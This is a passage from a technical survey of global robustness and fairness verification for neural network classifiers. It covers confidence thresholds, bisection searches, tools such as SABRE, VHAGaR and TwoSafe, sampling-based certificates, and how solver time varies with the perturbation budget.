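The experiments covered 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. The task in each problem was to determine whether one output could change by more than a given amount, with a time limit between 7 minutes and 2 hours. The last three columns of the table show how many problems each way of splitting solved after RaVeN had failed.

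| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Splitting on single neurons | Splitting on random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| Small colour photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 98 | 116 |

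RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. The single-neuron method chose its splits using the same kind of estimate as SABRE, but solved fewer problems in total than splitting on randomly chosen differences. Both the type of split and the choice of neuron therefore matter.

The colour photographs are the exception, because the better method there depends on the budget. At 1/256, splitting on single neurons solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At 2/256 they solved 11 and 10, and at 3/256 they solved 4 and 8. Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small budget keeps the differences small, so splitting on them removes little error. The network for these photographs also had many more unstable neurons than the other image networks, which weakened the effect of each split.

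The image problems are less global than the property's name suggests, because both inputs had to lie in a small box around one chosen image, with each pixel within 2/256 to 12/256 of its original value. The certificate covers every pair in that box that is within the budget, but no pairs outside the box. For ACAS Xu, the inputs ranged over the operating conditions that the original benchmark defines.

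SABRE is sound but would be incomplete even with unlimited time. Knowing the sign of every difference does not determine the sign of every neuron's input, so some approximation error can remain after the last possible split. Fukuda and colleagues accept this because hard problems usually have more differences to split on than the time limit allows. SABRE confirms a violation by running the network on the pair. An unsolved problem may therefore have a violation that SABRE did not find, or no violation.

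## Finding the lowest safe confidence threshold

Each solver query tests one value of κ, but users usually want to know κ*, the lowest value at which the property holds. A few queries are enough to approximate κ*, because violating pairs appear and disappear in a predictable order as ε and κ change.

### Two facts about violating pairs

A violating pair consists of two inputs within ε of each other that get different labels, the first with confidence above κ. A pair that violates the property at κ₂ also violates it at any lower threshold κ₁, because the first input's confidence is above κ₁ too and the other two conditions do not involve κ. So if the solver returns UNSAT at one threshold, the property holds at every higher threshold, and if it returns SAT, the property fails at every lower one.

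Raising the budget ε can only add input pairs, because two inputs within a smaller budget of each other are also within a larger one. A threshold that is safe for the larger budget is therefore safe for the smaller one, so κ* never falls as ε grows. At a fixed κ, the solver's answer can change only once as ε grows, from UNSAT to SAT.

These facts are about the answers, not solver time, but they save some work when one classifier is tested at several budgets. A pair that violates robustness at ε = 1 still violates it at ε = 2, so the search at ε = 2 can start from that pair's confidence.

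### Bisection

Athavale and colleagues (2024) start the search at κ = 0.5. If that query returns UNSAT, they stop. Otherwise they try 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and keep halving the remaining interval until they know the threshold to the nearest 0.05. The search took 45 seconds to find a threshold of 0.75 for a network trained on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants sorted into good and bad risks. Kresse and colleagues also use bisection with a tolerance of 0.05.

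Throughout the search, the interval runs from a threshold with a known violation up to a safe one. The upper end starts at 1, which needs no query because confidence cannot exceed 1. In the earlier eight-level example, a query at 0.5 returns SAT at both ε = 1 and ε = 4, and the search continues as follows.

| Step | κ tried, ε = 1 | Answer | Interval left | κ tried, ε = 4 | Answer | Interval left |
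|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | UNSAT | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | SAT | 0.75 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | UNSAT | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.875 | SAT | 0.875 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | UNSAT | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.9375 | SAT | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.53125 | SAT | 0.53125 to 0.5625 | 0.96875 | UNSAT | 0.9375 to 0.96875 |

Both searches stop when the interval is 0.03125 wide. They must return the upper end, because only that threshold is proven safe. At ε = 1 the search returns 0.5625, slightly above the true κ* of 0.55. At ε = 4 it returns 0.96875, while κ* is 0.95.

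This rounding matters when comparing classifiers. κ* values of 0.562 and 0.563 are practically the same, but two networks with those values would have reported thresholds of 0.5625 and 0.59375. A tolerance of 0.01 would take six steps instead of four, and 0.001 would take nine. The extra queries are all close to κ*, though, where Kresse and colleagues found that solving takes longer.

The search can also use the pair that the solver returns with each SAT answer. Running the classifier on the pair's first input gives an exact confidence c. The property then fails at every threshold below c, which may be well above the κ just tried. If a query at κ = c returns UNSAT, κ* is exactly c. At ε = 4, for instance, a query at 0.5 might return level 2, with confidence 0.70. A query at 0.70 might then return level 0, with confidence 0.95, and a query at 0.95 would return UNSAT. These three queries find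 κ* exactly, but in a bad case the search could raise κ in many small steps.

Bisection also depends on a correct answer to each query. A search that uses Athavale and colleagues' softmax approximation must therefore check each counterexample on the real network before raising the lower end of the interval. If a query times out, neither end can move, and the final interval may be much wider than the tolerance.

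### Vacuous thresholds

The guarantee at the example's threshold of 0.96875 is vacuous because no level has confidence above 0.95. The main query cannot distinguish this case, because it returns UNSAT both when all confident inputs are stable and when there are no confident inputs.

A second query can distinguish the two cases. It uses one copy of the classifier and looks for an input x such that

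x is well formed and conf(f(x)) > κ.

A SAT answer gives an input that the guarantee covers, and an UNSAT answer means the threshold is vacuous. The inequality has to be strict because the guarantee covers only inputs with confidence above κ. At ε = 4 and κ = 0.95, level 0 has a confidence of exactly 0.95, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Kresse and colleagues checked whether valid inputs reach the thresholds their search returned. For Adult, no valid input did at ε = 4 or ε = 5 in any of their models. For the five-class variant, which uses 2018 California census data and divides income into five brackets, valid inputs reached the thresholds in at least some of the models.

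The Adult result is plausible because these budgets are large. With up to 20 steps per numerical feature, ε = 4 lets all three features move by a fifth of their range at once, which can be enough to change even the most confident predictions. The tolerance of 0.05 is unlikely to be the main cause. The search found a violating input with confidence less than 0.05 below the returned threshold, so a finer search could at best give a guarantee for inputs within that band.

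Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe, but reply that such a network would be undesirable. Kresse and colleagues point out that Athavale and colleagues did not check whether any input exceeded their thresholds. This check is needed for their German Credit result, where they report violations at thresholds below 0.7 but proofs above 0.75, even at large budgets. They tested budgets up to 1.0. If all features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 1.0 allows any input to be changed into any other. The violations show that the network uses both labels, so every input has a differently labelled neighbour. At this budget, the property could hold for a threshold of 0.75 only if no input had confidence above 0.75.

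An UNSAT answer at κ = 0.5 can be uninformative for a different reason. In a two-class softmax network, confidence is above 0.5 except at exact ties, so by the walk argument, the property can hold at 0.5 only if changing the real-valued features never changes the label. Athavale and colleagues report that their Adult and Law School networks are robust for confidence above 0.5. Either these features never affect the networks' labels, or all the violations have confidence only slightly above 0.5. The first explanation would fit the Adult network, which is barely more accurate than always predicting the lower income.

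### How output bits limit the possible confidence values

The confidence of a logic gate network is a ratio of two counts, so it can take only finitely many values. With two classes and three output gates per class, these values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.67, 0.75 and 1. Every threshold from 0.75 to just below 1 therefore selects exactly the inputs with confidence 1.

With L output gates per class, the highest confidence below 1 is L/(L + 1). It occurs when all the winning class's gates and exactly one other gate are on. Kresse and colleagues give the example of 150 gates per class, where this value is 150/151. The same formula gives the other rows for the smallest and largest layers they used.

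| Output gates | Classes | Gates per class | Highest confidence below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 0.962 |
| 300 | 2 | 150 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 300 | 5 | 60 | 0.984 |

In the smallest five-class network, no input has a confidence between 0.909 and 1. Queries at 0.92 and 0.96 are therefore equivalent, although they differ by almost the full tolerance. If there are violations, κ* must be one of the possible confidence values, so bisecting a sorted list of those values would find it exactly.

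More output gates give a finer scale and can improve accuracy. On Adult, Kresse and colleagues reached 83.4% accuracy with 300 output gates and 150 gates in each earlier layer, compared with 82.6% with 150 output gates and 300 in each earlier layer. The larger output layer made verification considerably slower.

### Maximising the confidence of a violation

With VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen replace the series of yes-or-no queries with an optimisation problem over the score gap, δ, for each class. The direct formulation is to

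minimise δ such that every input with a gap of at least δ keeps its label under every permitted perturbation.

Mixed-integer solvers cannot handle "every" when it ranges over infinitely many inputs, so the researchers turn the problem round:

maximise δ such that some input has a gap of at least δ and some permitted perturbation changes its label.

The solution to the first problem is the lowest safe threshold, and the solution to the second is the highest threshold with a violation. Because the definition includes gaps of exactly δ, the two solutions differ by Δ, the smallest step the computer can represent. If the perturbation can turn any image into any other, the lowest safe threshold is Δ above the largest gap the network produces for the class, so no image reaches it and the threshold is vacuous.

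VHAGaR solves the second problem with two copies of the network and a 0/1 variable for each ReLU in each copy. The solver improves two bounds in parallel. It raises the lower bound by finding violating inputs, and reduces the upper bound by proving that no violation has a gap larger than the new bound. A user who stops early still gets an interval guaranteed to contain the answer. When the bounds meet, the answer is exact up to Δ.

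The number of 0/1 variables largely determines the difficulty, so VHAGaR looks for relations between the two copies. In one example, the perturbation blackens the corner pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and only one of the four neurons in the first layer receives that pixel. The other three have the same value in both copies, so each needs one 0/1 variable instead of two. The neuron that receives the pixel gives it a positive weight, so blackening the pixel cannot raise that neuron's value. VHAGaR passes such relations on to later layers, reversing an inequality where a weight is negative. Where this doesn't establish a relation, it can solve a smaller optimisation problem to check whether a neuron's value in one copy is always at least its value in the other. None of these constraints excludes a real violation.

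The second improvement is an attack that searches for both the input and the perturbation, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack searches only for a harmful change to a fixed image. VHAGaR starts from 10,000 images with widely varying confidence and uses gradients to adjust both the images and their perturbations. It tries to increase the confidence on each image while keeping the label of the perturbed copy wrong. The largest confidence gap among the successful images becomes a lower bound, so the solver can ignore every violation with a smaller gap. The attack also provides starting values for the 0/1 variables. For example, if a neuron is active in more than 95% of the successful images, the solver starts with that neuron set to active. A bad starting value can slow the search but cannot make the result wrong.

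Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on image networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and a time limit of three hours. They added a binary search over δ to Marabou and used it for comparison. They expressed thresholds as a percentage of the largest gap the network can produce for the class. The average distance between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast.

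The figure of 154.7 overstates how informative Marabou's bounds were. A threshold above 100% is vacuous, and Marabou's average upper bound was above 100% for every network and perturbation in the main comparison. In a separate test of VHAGaR's components, most of the speed-up came from the dependencies. The full tool was 78.6 times as fast as a version with neither the dependencies nor the attack, but only 1.7 times as fast as a version without just the attack.

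A threshold below 100% may still be too high for any realistic image to reach. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore also report the largest gap the network gives to an image in the dataset. The table shows their results for two networks that classify digits, when every pixel may change by up to the budget. All figures are averages over classes or pairs of classes.

| Network | Budget | Lowest safe threshold | Largest gap on a dataset image |
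|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 550 neurons, standard training | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 550 neurons, standard training | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |

The threshold rises with the budget, as it must by the monotonicity argument. At a budget of 0.1, it is typically higher than the gap for any image in the dataset, although some artificial inputs have gaps above it. The query for vacuous thresholds would find one of these inputs and return SAT, so the query is only a minimal test. Counting the realistic inputs with gaps above the threshold would show how useful the guarantee is.

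The threshold can differ widely between classes. For the 550-neuron network, blackening a 5 × 5 square near the centre cannot turn a 5 into a 4 if the gap for class 5 exceeds 2. Ruling out a change from 5 to 0 requires a gap of more than 13.

### What a sample can show

A violating pair whose first input has confidence c proves that κ* is at least c. Sampling can therefore give a lower bound on κ* but not an upper bound, because however many samples have passed, an untested input with higher confidence may have a violating neighbour.

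Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how far off sampling can be. They took 70,000 dataset images, found the largest gap among those that a perturbation could cause to be misclassified, and used it as the lower bound. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high. For the 100-neuron network at a budget of 0.1, the dataset images gave 42%, about half the true value of 80–81%, so a threshold of 42% would not guarantee robustness.

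They also tried 70,000 random inputs, and VHAGaR's lower bounds were 25.6 times as high as the results. This comparison is less fair to sampling, because the random baseline returned the average over its inputs instead of the maximum. Both kinds of sampling were about 116 times as fast as VHAGaR.

Other sampling methods estimate how robust a typical input is, without a confidence threshold. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, find the largest budget at which a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 95%, are locally robust. They compute the robustness radius for a sample of images and estimate the matching quantile of the radii, with a confidence interval. About 200 images were enough to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, or 100 if they assumed the radii follow a log-normal distribution. Li and colleagues sample inputs from a generative program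 and produce a curve that summarises the estimated risk across them.

### A certificate for most confident inputs

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, keep the confidence threshold but allow a small proportion of violations. Let X be a random input from the data distribution, and let r(X) be its distance to the nearest input with another label. For a budget ε and a threshold κ, they aim to prove that

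Pr(r(X) < ε, given that conf(f(X)) ≥ κ) < α.

In this method's notation, ρ is the budget and ε is a probability. The method draws random inputs, measures r and the confidence for each one, and plots them as points. The violations for a given ε and κ all lie in one corner of the plot, where r is below ε and confidence is at least κ.

If the sample is large enough, it will very probably contain a point from every such region whose probability is at least some small number p. When a region contains no sampled points, its probability must then be below p. The required sample size s satisfies

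s ≥ (2 / (p ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sp/8))],

where δ is the permitted probability that the sample misses a region it should have hit. The number of pixels, the number of classes and the size of the network do not appear in the formula, because the argument uses only the two measured quantities.

For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the formula gives 989,534 inputs. About 53,000 would be enough for a single pair of ε and κ chosen in advance. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so no bisection is needed. For each κ, the largest budget that the sample supports is the smallest r among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ.

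If no input has confidence above κ, the corner region has probability zero, so a bound on that probability is vacuous. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to show that at least a minimum share of inputs, p_min, reach the threshold, and they certify a threshold only if they can show this. The proportion of violations among confident inputs is then below p/p_min. With p = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, fewer than 1% of confident inputs are violations. Both parts of the guarantee hold together with at least 99% probability, because they allow an error probability of 0.005 for each.

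The meaning of the certificate also depends on how one measures r. Blohm and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a gradient-based attack, which finds a nearby input with another label but not necessarily the nearest one. It can therefore overestimate r, and the resulting certificate shows only that this attack rarely succeeds. They also used auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes a proven lower bound on r. It is slower, so they relaxed the parameters to p = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05. This reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs but raised the permitted share of violations among confident inputs to 5%.

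The experiments covered 40 networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters, far more than the exact methods can handle. In 211 of 230 runs, separate test images were consistent with the certificate. Of the other 19 runs, 17 used the attack and two used auto_LiRPA. Blohm and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative data may explain many of the failures, since five of the six failures for one type of digit network came from the same data split. Without the two affected groups of runs, they count 5 failures in 180, or 2.8%, compared with the 1% that the theory permits.

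The theory requires independent samples from the real data distribution. In the experiments, the researchers instead added random noise to validation images. They prove that if the sampling distribution differs from the real one by a total variation distance of Λ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the bound becomes

(p + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

The bound is very sensitive to Λ. With p = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%. When Λ is 0.005, the bound exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

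The certificate covers an attacker who perturbs an input drawn from the usual distribution. Even with perfect sampling, it protects less well against an attacker who can also choose the starting input, as a malware author can, because that attacker may look for one of the rare violations the certificate permits.

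## Measured solver time at different budgets and thresholds

Some studies time a single solver query at fixed ε and κ. Others report the total time of a search for κ*, which runs several queries at different thresholds. These totals are harder to compare across budgets because changing ε also changes which thresholds the search tests and how many queries return SAT or UNSAT, and both can affect the total. In the eight-level example, three of the four queries after the first returned UNSAT at ε = 1, while three of the four returned SAT at ε = 4.

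### Search totals for logic gate networks

Kresse and colleagues report the total time their SAT solver spends on all the queries in one bisection, for each network and each budget from 1 to 5. They trained five networks with different seeds for each layer size and set a limit of eight hours. On Adult and its five-class variant, the total was generally highest at ε = 1. They had expected this because a budget of 1 restricts the pairs of inputs most tightly.

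The paper plots the times on a logarithmic scale and does not give the factor by which ε = 1 was slower, so the result is only a ranking, with exceptions. The spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots, so a single unlucky circuit is unlikely to explain the order. On Adult, the searches at ε = 4 and ε = 5 were faster than the search at ε = 1 but ended at vacuous thresholds, so their certificates were less useful.

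German Credit was the hardest dataset. For some models with more than 150 gates per layer, the search finished within the time limit at some of the higher budgets, and Kresse and colleagues left these results out of their plot. This fits the pattern on Adult, but a run that hits the limit gives only a minimum time. The budgets also mean something different here, because German Credit has only five buckets per numerical feature. If each bucket corresponds to one bit, ε = 5 places no limit on how far a numerical value can change.

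The same paper also reports times for single fairness queries, with ε = 0, but not for single robustness queries at ε = 1 or above. Kresse and colleagues ran the fairness queries at a range of thresholds on a COMPAS model with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit model with 50. Solver time rose as κ approached the boundary between SAT and UNSAT answers, but every query took less than 10 seconds.

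Model size affected solver time much more than the threshold did in those two models. The fairness searches finished within eight hours for every model except the German Credit models with more than 100 gates per layer. For gender, the search finished for only one of the models with 150 gates and for none of the larger ones.

On Adult, Kresse and colleagues found that enlarging the output layer while keeping the earlier layers at 150 gates increased solver time substantially, whereas enlarging the earlier layers with the output layer fixed increased it only a little. Verification was generally faster on datasets with more classes, and they suggest that this is because confidence then has fewer possible values. They call for further study of what determines the running time.

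### Fixed thresholds on ReLU networks

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues timed single queries with TwoSafe, their zonotope-based tool, under a two-hour limit. κ is fixed, which makes the effect of the budget easier to isolate. The table lists their times in seconds for the human activity network (HAR). TwoSafe proved the property in every case with a time, except the one marked as a violation.

| κ | Asymmetric, ε = 0.001 | Asymmetric, ε = 0.01 | Symmetric, ε = 0.001 | Symmetric, ε = 0.01 |
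|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.40 | out of memory | 11.05 | 11.32 (violation) |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | out of memory | 12.44 | timeout |
| 0.8 | 1.43 | timeout | 10.48 | timeout |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | timeout | 9.85 | 10.75 |
| 0.99 | 2.36 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 7.24 |

At the smaller budget ε, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property within 3 seconds at every threshold κ. At ten times that budget, it proved the property only at κ = 0.99. The effect of ε on solver time therefore depends heavily on κ. The larger budget added 0.14 seconds at κ = 0.99, but at κ = 0.9 it increased the time from 1.40 seconds to more than two hours, at least 5,000 times as long.

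At ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, the solver failed to prove the asymmetric property because it is false, not because the proof was slow. For κ from 0.7 to 0.9, it is unknown whether the property is true.

The evidence that larger budgets take TwoSafe longer comes almost entirely from this network. Athavale and colleagues tested only one other network at more than one budget, a tiny network that predicts bar exam results. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the solver time for that network's asymmetric property from 1.34 to 1.45 seconds, a difference small enough to be noise.

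They tested the threshold more widely. The next table gives solver times in seconds at ε = 0.001 for the network that classifies particles at CERN (LHC) and the one that avoids aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu). A dash means they report no result.

| κ | LHC, asymmetric | LHC, symmetric | ACAS Xu, asymmetric | ACAS Xu, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 6,914 |
| 0.7 | timeout | timeout | 6,742 | 6,355 |
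| 0.8 | timeout | 58.35 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 37.90 | – | – |
| 0.99 | 2.35 | 5.40 | 182 | 146 |

On ACAS Xu, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 made the asymmetric proof 37 times as fast. For the symmetric property, TwoSafe needed the most splits at 0.6 and the fewest at 0.99. The time per split stayed at 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, so the number of splits accounts for almost all of the difference in time. However, these proofs may be vacuous.

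Athavale and colleagues conclude that a higher threshold generally reduces the time and describe the trade-off as smooth. The LHC results fit this description less well. The asymmetric proof took more than two hours at a threshold of 0.8, 0.70 seconds at 0.9, and 2.35 seconds at 0.99. At the smaller budget, HAR also took about a second longer at 0.99 than at 0.9. Increases of a second or two could reflect fixed overhead such as starting the program, so they are weak evidence that a higher threshold can increase the time. The abrupt LHC drop between 0.8 and 0.9 is too large for overhead to explain.

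The symmetric property sometimes took longer to prove than the asymmetric one, even though the asymmetric property implies it. On LHC at κ = 0.9, TwoSafe took 37.90 seconds for the symmetric property and 0.70 seconds for the asymmetric one. HAR shows the same pattern at ε = 0.001. A user who needs only the symmetric guarantee could therefore save time by trying the asymmetric query first.

### When a higher threshold takes longer

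With the 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues, which runs two copies of the network in Marabou, solver time instead rose with the threshold κ. In a fairness query about ethnicity on COMPAS, Marabou found a counterexample in 18 seconds at κ = 0.5 and in 26 seconds at 0.99. At 0.999 it proved that none exists, which took 171 minutes, about 400 times as long as the query at 0.99. All three queries used the same network and sensitive attribute, but the answer changed from SAT to UNSAT between the last two, so the jump reflects both the higher threshold and the different answer.

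The 2026 paper includes a similar case on LHC. At ε = 0.001, the 2024 method answered the asymmetric query in 1.2 to 1.5 seconds at each threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, but timed out at 0.99. The fast answers were all counterexamples, including the false one at 0.9. With the same network and budget, TwoSafe timed out at the lowest thresholds and was fast at the highest. The threshold's effect on solver time therefore depends on the tool as well as the network.

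For robustness, the 2024 paper shows each query's time as a colour on a scale from 0 to 60 seconds, so it gives no precise figures for the effect of ε. Athavale and colleagues report that the proofs for Adult, Law School and COMPAS took 50 seconds or less.

Kresse and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2024 running times and sometimes measured minutes instead. They discussed the problem at length with Athavale and colleagues but could not resolve it, and they mention undocumented changes as a possible cause. They therefore left out an experimental comparison of the two methods.

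In the 2026 paper, the 2024 method took about 2 seconds per query on the bar exam network, which is consistent with the original times. This is not an independent check, because five of the six researchers behind the 2026 paper also worked on the 2024 one. The network is also the smallest they tested. The disagreement mainly affects comparisons between papers. The COMPAS times of 26 seconds and 171 minutes come from the same paper and the same kind of machine, so their ratio is probably more reliable than either figure.

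### Perturbation size in VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested more kinds of perturbation than the other studies. Their times cover the whole search for the lowest safe threshold, as do the totals of Kresse and colleagues, but their tool, VHAGaR, solves one optimisation problem instead of bisecting. They ran VHAGaR for every pair of an original class and a target class, with a three-hour limit, and averaged the results.

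The table gives these averages in minutes for three kinds of perturbation:

- **Pixels:** every pixel may change by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5.
- **Brightness:** the whole image may become brighter by up to 0.1, 0.25 or 1.
- **Patch:** the pixels in a square near the centre may change arbitrarily, and the square's sides are up to 3, 5 or 9 pixels long.

In each case, the larger sizes include every change that the smaller ones allow.

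| Network | Perturbation | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 neurons | Pixels | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Pixels | 180 | 166 | 1.2 |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Pixels | 4.9 | 2.4 | – |
| Digits, 100 neurons | Brightness | 9.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Brightness | 180 | 94 | 44 |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Brightness | 88 | 65 | 55 |
| Clothing, 550 neurons | Brightness | 118 | 162 | 180 |
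| Digits, 100 neurons | Patch | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Patch | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Patch | 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Clothing, 550 neurons | Patch | 9.2 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Colour photographs, 664 neurons | Patch | 51 | 35 | 63 |

On the digit networks, the solver took less time at larger perturbations, except that one patch size took 0.1 minutes longer than a smaller one. These results agree with those of Kresse and colleagues, even though the digit networks have real-valued inputs and the solver is mixed-integer. ReLU networks are therefore not always slower to verify at larger budgets.

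On the clothing and photograph networks, the middle patch size was the fastest and the largest was the slowest. For brightness, the clothing network completely reversed the digit pattern, with times rising from 118 to 180 minutes as the range grew, but the faster searches left more uncertainty. When the search stopped, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds on the threshold were on average 35 percentage points apart for the smallest brightness range, 24 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. This may be because some class pairs finished quickly while others reached the time limit with very loose bounds.

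The solver's fastest answers are the least useful. For pixel changes of up to 0.5, the lowest safe threshold on both digit networks tested was 98% to 99% of the largest score gap each network can produce. The gaps on dataset images are all far smaller, so these certificates cover none of those images.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran simpler versions of VHAGaR. For brightness on the 100-neuron network, the basic mixed-integer encoding took 34.6 minutes for the smallest range and 18.5 for the largest. Adding the relations between the two copies reduced these times to 18 and 8.2 minutes, and adding the attack reduced them to 9.2 and 4.8. The smallest range took about twice as long as the largest in all three versions, so neither technique causes the trend in this case.

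The position of a patch can affect solver time far more than its size. On the 100-neuron network, a patch of up to 5 pixels took half a minute near the centre and 131 minutes in the corner. A patch of up to 9 pixels took 0.2 minutes near the centre and 71 minutes in the corner. The smaller patch took longer in the corner on all five networks with results for both sizes there.

Solver time also depends on how the network was trained. The 100-neuron network in the table, which had adversarial training, took 9.2 minutes for the smallest brightness range and 5.3 for the middle one. A network of the same shape without adversarial training took 33 and 25 minutes. Local verification often shows the reverse. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) found that adversarial training generally increased the computing resources needed to verify individual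 images. One pair of small networks is too little evidence to show that global verification behaves differently in general.

### How time changes with the radius in local verification

In local verification, a larger budget only enlarges the neighbourhood of one input. Zhang and colleagues took an early set of measurements with BDD4BNN, their 2021 tool for turning binarised networks into decision diagrams. They built a diagram for the neighbourhood of each of ten digit images and varied the number of pixels that could flip, with a limit of eight hours per image. The table gives the average time in seconds.

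| Network | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons | 0.25 | 4.17 | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5 timeouts) |
| 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons | 0.65 | 22.7 | 653 | 17,399 (1 timeout) | all out of memory |
| 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons | 5.52 | 5.73 | 6.60 | 11.6 | 238 |
| 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons | 12.4 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 403 | 11,058 (1 timeout) |

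Running time rose with every additional flip on all eight networks tested this way. On the first network in the table, going from two flips to five multiplied the time by about 9,000, which is similar to the growth in the number of images in the neighbourhood, a factor of about 16,000. On the third network, the neighbourhood grew about eight million times over the same range, but the time only doubled. The number of inputs is therefore a poor predictor of running time, even in local verification.

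BDD4BNN has a harder task than a verifier that only returns yes or no. It represents the whole neighbourhood so that it can count the violations, and therefore cannot stop at the first one. Its results show how the time needed for a full description grows, and a SAT solver could behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also tried to encode the entire input space of a network with 64 inputs. That timed out, although neighbourhoods of six flips had taken an average of 3 seconds on the same network.

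*E-Globe* (2026) provides newer measurements for ten digit images. One step of its method uses nonlinear optimisation to find an upper bound on how robust the correct classification is to the worst perturbation. This step took an average of 0.38 seconds when each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and 1.36 seconds when the limit was 0.1. These times cover only that step, not a complete proof.

The same experiment covers α-CROWN, a fast method that computes a lower bound without an exhaustive search. Its time rose only from 0.10 to 0.11 seconds, while the average gap between its bound and the exact value grew from 0.47 to 35.5. A larger budget can therefore make an incomplete method like this one less precise without making it much slower.

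A query to a complete verifier may unpredictably take very long or never finish. Bosman and colleagues therefore search for the robustness radius by running queries at several radii in parallel. When one query returns an answer, they stop any others that the answer has made unnecessary and start new ones.

### The measurements side by side

In the table, "larger" and "higher" describe the quantity that the researchers varied, while the third column lists what they kept the same.

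| Method | Property | What was fixed | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver, Kresse and colleagues | Global robustness, total for a search over κ | Network and search tolerance | Larger ε: generally faster, with ε = 1 the slowest |
| SAT solver, Kresse and colleagues | Global fairness, single queries | Network and ε = 0 | Slower as κ approaches the lowest safe threshold |
| TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues (2026) | Global robustness on HAR | Network and κ | Larger ε: little change at 0.99, but timeouts or memory failures at most lower thresholds |
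| TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues (2026) | Global robustness | Network and ε | Higher κ: usually faster, but slightly slower from 0.9 to 0.99 for the asymmetric property on LHC and HAR |
| Marabou, Athavale and colleagues (2024) | Global fairness on COMPAS | Network and sensitive attribute | Higher κ: slower, with a jump when the answer changed to UNSAT |
| VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | Global robustness, search for the lowest safe score gap | Network and kind of perturbation | Larger perturbation: faster on digits, mixed on clothing and photographs |
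| BDD4BNN, Zhang and colleagues | Local robustness, counting violations | Network and image | More flips: slower, often steeply |
| Upper-bound step, *E-Globe* | Local robustness | Set of ten images | Larger ε: slower, by a factor of 3.6 |

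## Why a smaller budget can cost more, and when it costs less

The slowest budget for Kresse and colleagues' logic gate networks is generally ε = 1. They suggest one reason is that it constrains the two inputs more tightly than a larger budget does, but they did not test this. The explanation is incomplete, because extra constraints can also make a formula easier to refute. Athavale and colleagues attribute the opposite trend in ReLU networks to larger budgets loosening their tool's bounds. Complexity theory shows that a small budget does not make a global query easy in general, but it does not predict which budget will be slowest.

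### One flip is already hard

In a local query, a small budget makes the problem easy. Suppose an input has 100 bits and the budget limits the total number of flips. At a budget of 1, we can run the classifier on the input and the 100 inputs that are one flip away, which takes 101 evaluations. A budget of 2 takes 5,051. For any fixed budget k, the number of evaluations grows no faster than the k-th power of the number of bits. The coNP-completeness proof by Shi and colleagues is consistent with this because it uses a k as large as the number of input bits.

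Goyal and Dutta found a similar dependence on the attacker's freedom when they studied whether covering a rectangle of an image can change the label a binarised network assigns. The problem is NP-complete if every covered pixel can take its own value, and their proof uses a rectangle that covers the whole image. If all covered pixels must share one colour, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches at most once as that colour varies, so a solver only needs to test one colour from each interval between switches.

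A global query does not come with an input to start from, and finding one can be hard even when only one bit may flip. Take any Boolean formula φ over the bits x and add one more bit, y. Then build the classifier

g(x, y) = φ(x) AND y.

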